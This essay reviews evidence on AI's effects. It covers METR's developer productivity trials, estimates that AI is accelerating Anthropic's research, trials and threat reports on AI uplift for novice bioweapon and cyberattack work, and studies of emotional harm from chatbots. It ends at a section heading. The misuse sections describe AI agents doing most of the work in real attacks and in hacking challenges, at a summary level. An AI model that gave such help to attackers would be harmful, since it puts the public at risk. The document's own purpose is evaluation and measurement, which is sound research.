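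Some developers declined to take part or dropped out because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR concludes that the trial is missing the developers with the highest expectations of AI, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound. That is likely but not certain, because people can refuse to give up AI for reasons other than speed. One developer from the first trial hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!", and most participants in that trial kept using Cursor although AI had slowed them down. But developers in the first trial had some idea which tasks AI would help with most, so the tasks developers withheld from the second trial probably did have larger time savings than the rest.

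METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It judges from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and that the lower pay contributed. The trial can't separate the two causes because pay and tools changed together. If pay mattered more than METR thinks, the problem would be easier to fix.

Abandoning a task after random assignment makes the two groups of tasks less comparable, whereas withholding a task beforehand changes what the trial covers. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose 20 tasks are each forecast to take 6 hours without AI, but half would take 4 hours and half 8, and AI halves every time. If each group gets five tasks of each length, the ten tasks with AI average 3 hours. If developers then abandon two of the 8-hour tasks in the group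 without AI, the remaining eight average 5.5 hours instead of 6, and the saving appears to be 45% instead of 50%. Adjusting for the forecasts wouldn't help, because developers only found out that the abandoned tasks were hard after starting them.

Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting their time. Suppose a developer uses AI to finish two tasks in one hour, and each would have taken an hour by hand. If she records an hour for each task, AI appears to save no time, even though it halved the total. Some developers also said that the quality of their work, such as how many tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. In those cases, the times being compared are for slightly different products.

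### How much could the missing tasks matter?

The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) compares AI's effect across the tasks that developers did submit. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff to make the difference between tasks large and reports no uncertainty intervals, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be due to chance.

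TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones AI had helped most. This raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise, not a best guess, and the two assumptions probably err in opposite directions. Half is probably too high, because 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. But the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data, with larger savings than TFD assumed. For example, a task that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20 has a saving of 90%.

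If developers withheld a fifth of their work, the overall saving would be about 7% if AI saved 12% on those tasks, and about 23% if it saved 90%. Reanalysing the submitted tasks can't show which figure is closer to the truth. METR could narrow the range by asking developers to list every task they work on, including the ones they won't submit, and to forecast the time for each with and without AI.

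AI's effect may vary a lot. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the early-2025 trial, found that the trial's data were compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns, even without further progress in AI. If effects vary that much, a modest change in who takes part or what they submit can shift the average substantially.

### Would a different trial work better?

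One of METR's proposals is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. People who won't give up AI for months might do so for a week. But participants can more easily put off tasks that suit AI until the end of a short trial, so researchers would need a list of each person's work from before recruitment.

Even with perfect compliance, the trial would compare work done with AI to work done by people who have just lost it. One participant likened working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone in that position may be slower than she was before she used AI. As in the IMPACT trial, where some patients had to stop a drug that was working, part of the measured effect would come from the withdrawal. The effect of losing AI is the right estimand for a company worried about an outage, but not for one asking how much its output has grown since its staff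 adopted AI.

In a fixed-task trial, METR would choose the tasks, so developers could not withhold any, and people with and without AI would attempt the same ones. The trial would be less realistic, since the assigned tasks may suit AI unusually well or involve code the developer has never seen. Researchers could reduce this problem by drawing tasks at random from each developer's backlog. Developers who refuse to work without AI would still not take part.

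METR's third option is to randomize developers to use AI for everything or for nothing. Such a trial could capture task substitution and the use of several agents at once. But METR expects more people to refuse, because half would lose AI entirely. The trial would also be less precise, since it would no longer compare each developer's tasks with and without AI. If output varied between developers with a standard deviation of half the average, a trial with 57 developers in two nearly equal groups would give a 95% interval of about ±26 percentage points for AI's effect. Records of each developer's earlier output would narrow the interval.

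A short, well-paid trial on tasks drawn from real backlogs looks like the best way to measure time savings. Researchers could avoid almost all refusals by randomly assigning developers either this year's tool or last year's, but the result would show only what the newer tool adds over the older one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A trial can't easily show whether AI is speeding up a whole company's research. Researchers at an AI company share code, computing power and results, and all their work feeds into the same few models, so there are no separate units to compare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore relies on a change in trend. METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice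 as Fast* (2026), the staff concluded that the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well.

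This resembles an interrupted time series with no untreated group. The old trend stands in for what would have happened without AI's help, so anything else that changed the trend counts as an effect of AI unless the analyst can rule it out. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It couldn't dismiss everything else:

- The earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year when 13 would have been normal, and then by 19. The increase looks like 1.9 times, but it is only about 1.5 times the normal rate.
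- The company may have made a single large advance and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. Adding the unreleased models makes a lasting change more plausible, and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.
- More people may have been doing the research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.
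- The scores may be a poor measure of progress. Models now do so well on many of the tests that further improvement is hard to detect, and the scores say little about open-ended work.

Data from other developers can't show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, because those companies use AI in their research too. When METR included those companies' models, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

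The timing isn't clear evidence that AI caused the acceleration either. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the trend changed. Its estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration is a subjective judgment and applies to October 2026. If that estimate is right and progress is twice as fast as before, then progress without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be making progress 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. For total accelerations of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1.

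Readers can't check that 80% figure. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speedup. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but it means the public can see METR's judgment without the argument for it. Full publication might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

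The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress. In August 2026 the company wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2 with data like these. The policy also uses a different baseline from METR's, the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was slow for part of 2024 and 2025, a doubling of METR's baseline could fall short of a doubling of the policy's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

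### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The answers share the weaknesses of other self-estimates, but they don't necessarily contradict a doubling of progress, because research also depends on computing power. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run.

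Cotra estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration, so they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

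That is close to the 12 in the polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. In July, Kwa had guessed that research progress would double when researchers were only about 3.5 times as productive. The required speedup depends so heavily on the model of research that a wide range of poll results would have seemed to fit.

### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures AI's role more directly, with an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated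 how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

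Like a usage log, the index doesn't show how the work would have gone without Claude, so it doesn't estimate uplift. The share of tasks Claude leads can grow even if AI takes over none of the existing work. Suppose a team does 100 tasks by hand. It still does all of them but adds 35 small experiments, led by Claude, that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%.

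Using Claude to rate Claude is a weakness, since the model may misjudge its own contribution. A constant error would distort the level of the index more than the direction of its trend, and a rise from under 1% to 26% is large. But because the scale has discrete levels, if Claude was just short of leading many kinds of work in February, a small improvement across all of them could produce a large jump in the index. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one, and they could check a sample of the ratings with the people who did the work.

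*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that companies track how far they have automated research, because scores on model tests may not reflect it. One proposed measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Financial accounts are harder to misjudge than a rating of who led a task, but spending on computing power can rise for reasons unrelated to automation.

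Anthropic could get a randomized benchmark for at least part of the question without making anyone work without AI. Its staff get new models before the public does, and METR used the dates on which models became available to most employees. The company could give each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early, then compare their output with other teams' to measure what the model added. The estimate would probably be too low, because teams that share code and results would affect each other. The trial would not measure how much faster the company's models were improving, but it would be the first to test some of the staff's estimates.

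## What can logs and incident reports show about help with misuse?

Novices will usually work without AI if paid, so trials of AI help with misuse have less trouble with participants who refuse than METR's trials did. The main difficulty for misuse trials is that the people of most concern will never enrol. Companies and governments therefore also look at banned accounts, incident reports and crime figures, which do cover real offenders. A few trials with ordinary volunteers now offer a partial check on this evidence.

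### Active Site's trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial in biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Everyone had the internet, and a randomly chosen group also had the best AI models of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

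Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or it might have more than doubled it.

The interval is this wide because, for a rare outcome, precision depends on the number of successes much more than on the number of participants. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly:

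√(1 ÷ successes with AI + 1 ÷ successes without AI) = √(1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 0.67

The true ratio could plausibly be higher or lower than the estimate by a factor of up to 3.7 (e^(1.96 × 0.67) ≈ 3.7). With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, that factor would fall to about 1.5. At the actual sample size, two more successes in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

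The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the number of successes divided by the number of failures).

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 steps within tasks. The step count is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones and is counted at each.

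Novices using mid-2025 models therefore seem likely to get a modest benefit and unlikely to get a very large one. But the pooled analysis wasn't part of the original plan, and it covers single tasks rather than the whole sequence.

The trial seems sound. Four people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI to help them study, but leaving them out changed no conclusion. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. The result for the task that the most people completed, after a warm-up exercise, deserves more caution. Success was 69% with AI and 55% without, a difference that could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when the researchers left out people who had missed more than four of the 39 sessions, and excluding them can make the groups less comparable.

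### Written answers and hacking challenges

Computer-based studies have found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems for up to 13 hours each. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it.

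Only ten people answered the questions in six of the study's eight sets, and they alternated between working with and without AI rather than being randomly assigned. Alternation is unlikely to have produced such a large difference, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

The contrast with Active Site's result probably has more to do with the tasks. A novice can copy a model's answer to a written question, and the models often scored higher alone than novices did with a model's help. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the model's instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and know what to ask next. The two studies estimate different quantities, so neither result refutes the other.

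Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports another large figure for written plans, the UK AI Security Institute's finding that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. The institute also says that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. Their success alone doesn't show that they needed AI, since some of Active Site's novices succeeded without it.

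*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity trial that RAND ran for the same institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to AI for three simulated attacks. Most effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds.

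Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but randomization doesn't make the finishers in the two groups comparable. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, the AI group's finishers would include more slow people, and 2.2 would be too low. The trial also measured something different from Active Site's, because the models still had their safeguards. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

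Newer models soon made RAND's result out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. This was not a trial, but a new control group would have added little, because the earlier trial had already shown that people hardly ever complete the harder challenges without AI. The challenges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, so real targets may be harder. Nobody appears to have published a similar update of Active Site's trial, which tested models that are now well over a year old.

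Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a hacking competition with 958 that didn't. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high. But the teams chose whether to use agents, and people who can set up a good agent probably have other useful skills, so selection bias could explain much of the gap.

The competition's results also differ from those of two other studies on who gains from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled ones had weaker results. In RAND's trial, novices appeared to gain more than technical participants. *Decompiling the synergy*, a study of 48 people working out what unfamiliar programs do, found that AI nearly doubled novices' comprehension and did little for experts. The disagreement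 could come from selection, but agents may also require more skill to use than chatbots.

### Checking weaker evidence against Active Site's trial

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict Active Site's results before they were released. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks, and the differences and ratios they imply.

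| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated AI's effect in percentage points, because the trial's 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6. They expected far too many novices with AI to succeed. But their overall forecast of the ratio, 2.3, falls inside the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubled a novice's small chance of success. The virologists' predicted success rates were the least accurate, yet they predicted the smallest ratio.

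Model tests also suggested that AI would help more than it did. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a novice with o3 can still get less help than one with an expert at her side, because an expert looks at the experiment without being asked, while 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to analyse. Novices also had trouble recognising bad advice. On one core task, where the models often gave wrong answers, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to request the right ones.

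Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, which moved their opinions toward the trial's result. Participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's developers, by contrast, barely changed their minds after using AI, perhaps because a failed experiment is easier to notice than slow progress in coding. However, new tasks opened during the trial, and the models were better at some than others, so AI may have become less useful as the weeks passed, and participants' opinions could have been accurate all along.

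The trial also shows what a company might have learned from its usage logs. The logs would cover only people with AI, so an analyst would probably ask whether heavier users did better. Hong and colleagues tested this on the one task with enough successes and found an odds ratio of 1.39 for heavier use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). They concluded that people who used AI more did not perform better, but that is too strong, because the interval includes both no difference and much higher odds of success among heavier users.

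For the same task, the randomized comparison gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 for having access to AI versus not having it, with an interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.5. This measures something different from the other figure, which compares heavier with lighter users. Even a precise figure for heavier use would be hard to interpret, because both keen participants and those who are stuck may consult AI more often.

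### What companies' threat reports measure

AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the kind of attacker, what the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think this suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

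The scores don't measure uplift. An experienced hacker who asks Claude for a program he could have written himself can score as high as someone who could never have written it. Guru and colleagues explain that a score shows how concerning a case is, but they later describe what distinguishes the people who "get the most uplift from AI", which the scores can't show.

Changes in detection could explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. A rough calculation suggests that to explain all of it, detection would have to improve about two and a half times for higher-risk accounts and not at all for low-risk ones. Suppose that in each half-year 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts misuse Claude, and that the company at first catches 20% of each group. It bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If it later catches 51%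 of the higher-risk accounts and still only 20% of the low-risk ones, it bans 200 low-risk and 255 higher-risk accounts, and the higher-risk share becomes 56%. Such a large improvement for only one group seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain a good part of the rise.

The choice of cases is another problem. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, chosen because investigators knew enough about them to classify their methods. Investigators may learn most about the cases that worry them most. If they became more thorough during the year, that could also raise the average score.

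Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers moving from simple prompts to systems of several autonomous agents. This agreement makes the trend more credible, because Google and Anthropic are less likely to make the same mistake independently than one company is to repeat its own mistake. But the agreement is weaker evidence if both companies began looking for agents at about the same time.

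In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic also tries to estimate how much harm AI added. In one case, data thieves took login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic argues that individuals now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

That may well be right, but it relies on investigators' judgment of what would have happened without AI. They face the same problem as a language model estimating from a transcript how long a task would have taken by hand. The thieves also appeared to belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for several large data thefts. Without AI, they probably would still have stolen data, though perhaps less of it or more slowly. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse", so nobody could calculate average uplift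 from them.

Logs are even less informative about biology, because a conversation records what someone asked for but usually not what they later achieved in a laboratory. According to WDBO, Anthropic says its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. A company can't establish that from misuse cases alone, and also has to test what its models can do for people with that level of skill.

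### The missing denominator

Counts of banned accounts, like incident reports, leave out the number of users. If a company bans 300 accounts in one half-year and 600 in the next, but its number of users also doubles, the rate of misuse is unchanged. Percentages have the same weakness. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code, but we can't tell whether attackers favour it without knowing how many of Anthropic's other customers use it.

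To estimate uplift, researchers also need records of similar attacks attempted without AI, which the company doesn't have. It also can't see people who use other models for attacks. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

Incident databases cover more than one company, but they depend on what journalists and courts notice. A phone scam that uses a cloned voice is newsworthy, while nobody may ever realise that a chatbot corrected the spelling in a fraudulent email. A database can therefore contain more examples of a rare use of AI than of a common one.

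Official crime figures avoid this problem because they include crimes whether or not AI was involved. But reporting habits change too. If 200,000 frauds happen every year and the share that victims report rises from 50% to 60%, recorded fraud goes up from 100,000 to 120,000 even though the number of frauds is the same.

Crime figures and incident databases can also show different trends without either being wrong. Suppose that recorded fraud stays at 100,000 cases a year while the number involving AI rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The same totals could arise in two ways. Criminals may have switched methods, in which case AI has added little or no crime. Or banks may have improved their checks, so that fraud would have fallen to 91,000 cases without AI, and AI accounts for the other 9,000.

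### Who gets caught?

One way to add a comparison group is to ask whether offenders use AI more than other people do. Suppose researchers find that 30% of caught offenders used AI in the year before their offence, against 20% of similar people who had committed no offence. The odds ratio is:

(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 1.7

This looks like evidence that AI leads to crime. But suppose that offenders who use AI are twice as likely to be caught, perhaps because chatbot companies report them to the police. In this example, there are 3,400 offenders in all:

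| | All offenders | Chance of being caught | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Did not use AI | 2,800 | 5% | 140 |

AI users make up 60 of the 200 people caught, or 30%, but only 600 of the 3,400 offenders, or about 18%. That is slightly below the 20% among other people. The same correction applies to any study of this kind:

true odds ratio = observed odds ratio ÷ relative chance of being caught

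If AI users were twice as likely to be caught, the true odds ratio would be 1.71 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.86, which reverses the association. If AI instead halved people's chance of being caught, the true odds ratio would be about 3.4. Researchers rarely know the relative chance of capture, but they can report how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. Here, the association disappears if AI users are 1.7 times as likely to be caught.

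Even an odds ratio of 3.4 wouldn't show that AI caused the crimes. Young people might be more likely both to use AI and to commit online fraud, and someone who has already decided to commit fraud may start using AI to do it. The study would also have to ask both groups about their AI use in general, because they can't be compared on AI use in crimes when only one group committed any.

Who gets caught can also distort estimates of how well AI works for offenders. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may get caught and appear in the records as a failure, while someone who uses it well may never appear. Records of caught offenders could then make AI look useless for crime, even if it had helped most of the people who got away. A company's logs could instead make AI look more useful than it is, if the company's detectors mainly pick out skilled attackers by the tools they request and miss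 clumsy beginners.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

One well-documented case can show that a kind of misuse is possible. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had an AI agent carry out many stages of their attacks autonomously, from scouting targets to stealing data.

Logs are also good evidence of how people misuse AI. In the sample that Guru and colleagues analysed, 69% of accounts used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. This loosely matches RAND's trial, where novices gained most on the first questions in each simulated attack. But heavy use at one stage doesn't prove that AI makes the most difference there, because that stage may just involve the most work. Researchers could use figures like these to choose realistic tasks for the next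 trial.

Trends in detected misuse are believable if the detection method stays the same. A company that has kept its old conversations could run one detector over the whole period, instead of comparing results from last year's detector with results from this year's. It could then report cases per million active users for each product. This would still miss people who learned to disguise their requests, but it would remove the most obvious source of false trends, which is changes in the detector.

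Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. To help estimate uplift, the database would need to include attacks in which investigators found no sign of AI, and record the same facts about every attack, such as how many people took part, how long it took and whether it succeeded. An analyst could then compare similar attacks with and without AI, although selection bias would remain because attackers choose their tools.

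Trials have different gaps from logs and incident reports. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, supplied a fully equipped laboratory and barred them from asking anyone else for help. A determined attacker would have to find his own equipment, which makes the task harder, but he could also spend years on it instead of 156 hours and recruit people who know more than he does. According to METR's post on the trial, nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate AI's real-world effects in biology.

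The same post points out that Active Site's trial directly covers only the danger that AI could let novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Experts might gain more than novices because they can recognise a model's mistakes, or less because they already know most of what it can tell them. Testing this is difficult because experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

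For the rarest and worst outcomes, people have to use judgment to convert trial results into risks. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After seeing Active Site's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk of an outbreak, or a little more. Researchers can't check that conversion against incident records, because such outbreaks are too rare.

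## Do correlational studies and trials agree about emotional harm from chatbots?

Studies of people who chose to use chatbots tend to link heavier use with loneliness and lower wellbeing. Trials have found small effects or none, and the effects are not always in the same direction. Researchers can study most emotional effects in ordinary volunteers, so there are now enough trials to ask whether the two kinds of evidence really conflict.

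### What OpenAI and MIT randomized

The largest project included both a correlational study and a trial. For the correlational study, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to look for emotional content in over 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users who answered a pop-up. They found that a small minority of heavy users accounted for most of the emotional content. Some users' conversations became more emotional over the months, but the researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether the model or something in the users' lives was responsible.

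The project also included a 28-day trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a professional-sounding version or speak to a more emotionally engaging one. They also randomized whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice, and whether the voice sounded male or female.

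Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to 28. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. Because participants chose their own dose, this result is as observational as a survey's, even though the data come from a trial. People who socialized less to begin with also went on to use the chatbot slightly more. The link between time spent and the change in socializing is weak, with time spent accounting for about 5% of the variation (a correlation of −0.22, squared).

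Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so adjusting for time can also bias the randomized comparisons. Fang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for minutes of use. But people used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore keener to use the chatbot than someone who spoke for six minutes, which was typical for the engaging voice. If keen users are lonelier for other reasons, comparing people with equal minutes will make voice look better than text even if it has no effect. A fair comparison would not adjust for minutes of use.

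The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every group used it. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain that.

The project includes something close to a within-study comparison, though of emotional content and not of harm. In ordinary use, most signs of emotional content were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. When Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use voice or text, they found no clear sign that voice made conversations more emotional. They conclude that people who want emotional conversations choose voice. The trial's assigned topics and different mix of users may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. An analyst with only the usage logs could easily have concluded that voice made conversations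 more emotional.

### Three studies of AI companions

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer characters that act as friends, partners or confidants. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people, using matching and difference-in-differences. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart.

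| | Replika trial | Reddit study | Character.AI study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 183 paid volunteers, of whom 155 finished | 1,984 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" | 1,182 regular users, of whom 439 returned |
| Dose | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Self-chosen, followed for a year | Self-chosen, followed for about a year |
| Comparison | Word games | Users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots, users of voice assistants, and other Reddit users | Heavier users with lighter users |
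| Outcome | Questionnaires on loneliness and social health | Share of posts that software classed as lonely, depressed or suicidal | Questionnaire on wellbeing |
| Result | No significant difference in either | Lonely posts rose 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more than in the comparison groups, and suicidal ones 0.6 to 1.4 points more | No significant direct link between use at the start and later wellbeing, but small indirect links (−0.02 to −0.03) |

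The trial's result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the trial could have missed a moderate harm or benefit. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.3 SD. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial.

The Reddit study has the opposite problem, because its large sample makes small differences significant whether or not Replika caused them. Loneliness and suicidal language rose relative to all three comparison groups, which is stronger evidence than a rise relative to only one. Anxious language was 20% less common than among voice-assistant users but didn't differ significantly from that of other Reddit users. However, Yuan and colleagues count "treatment" as starting with a person's first post in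 a Replika forum, and they analyse each person's whole posting history. Someone who joins a forum about companionship will probably write more about loneliness there, and "I was so lonely before I met my Replika" could count as a lonely post.

A change to the app could also have produced the rise. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) recounts that users' posts became sadder after Replika's owner removed erotic roleplay in early 2023. Many people may have first posted in a Replika forum because of that change. Their distress would be real, but it would come from losing a feature of the companion rather than from using a companion.

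### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

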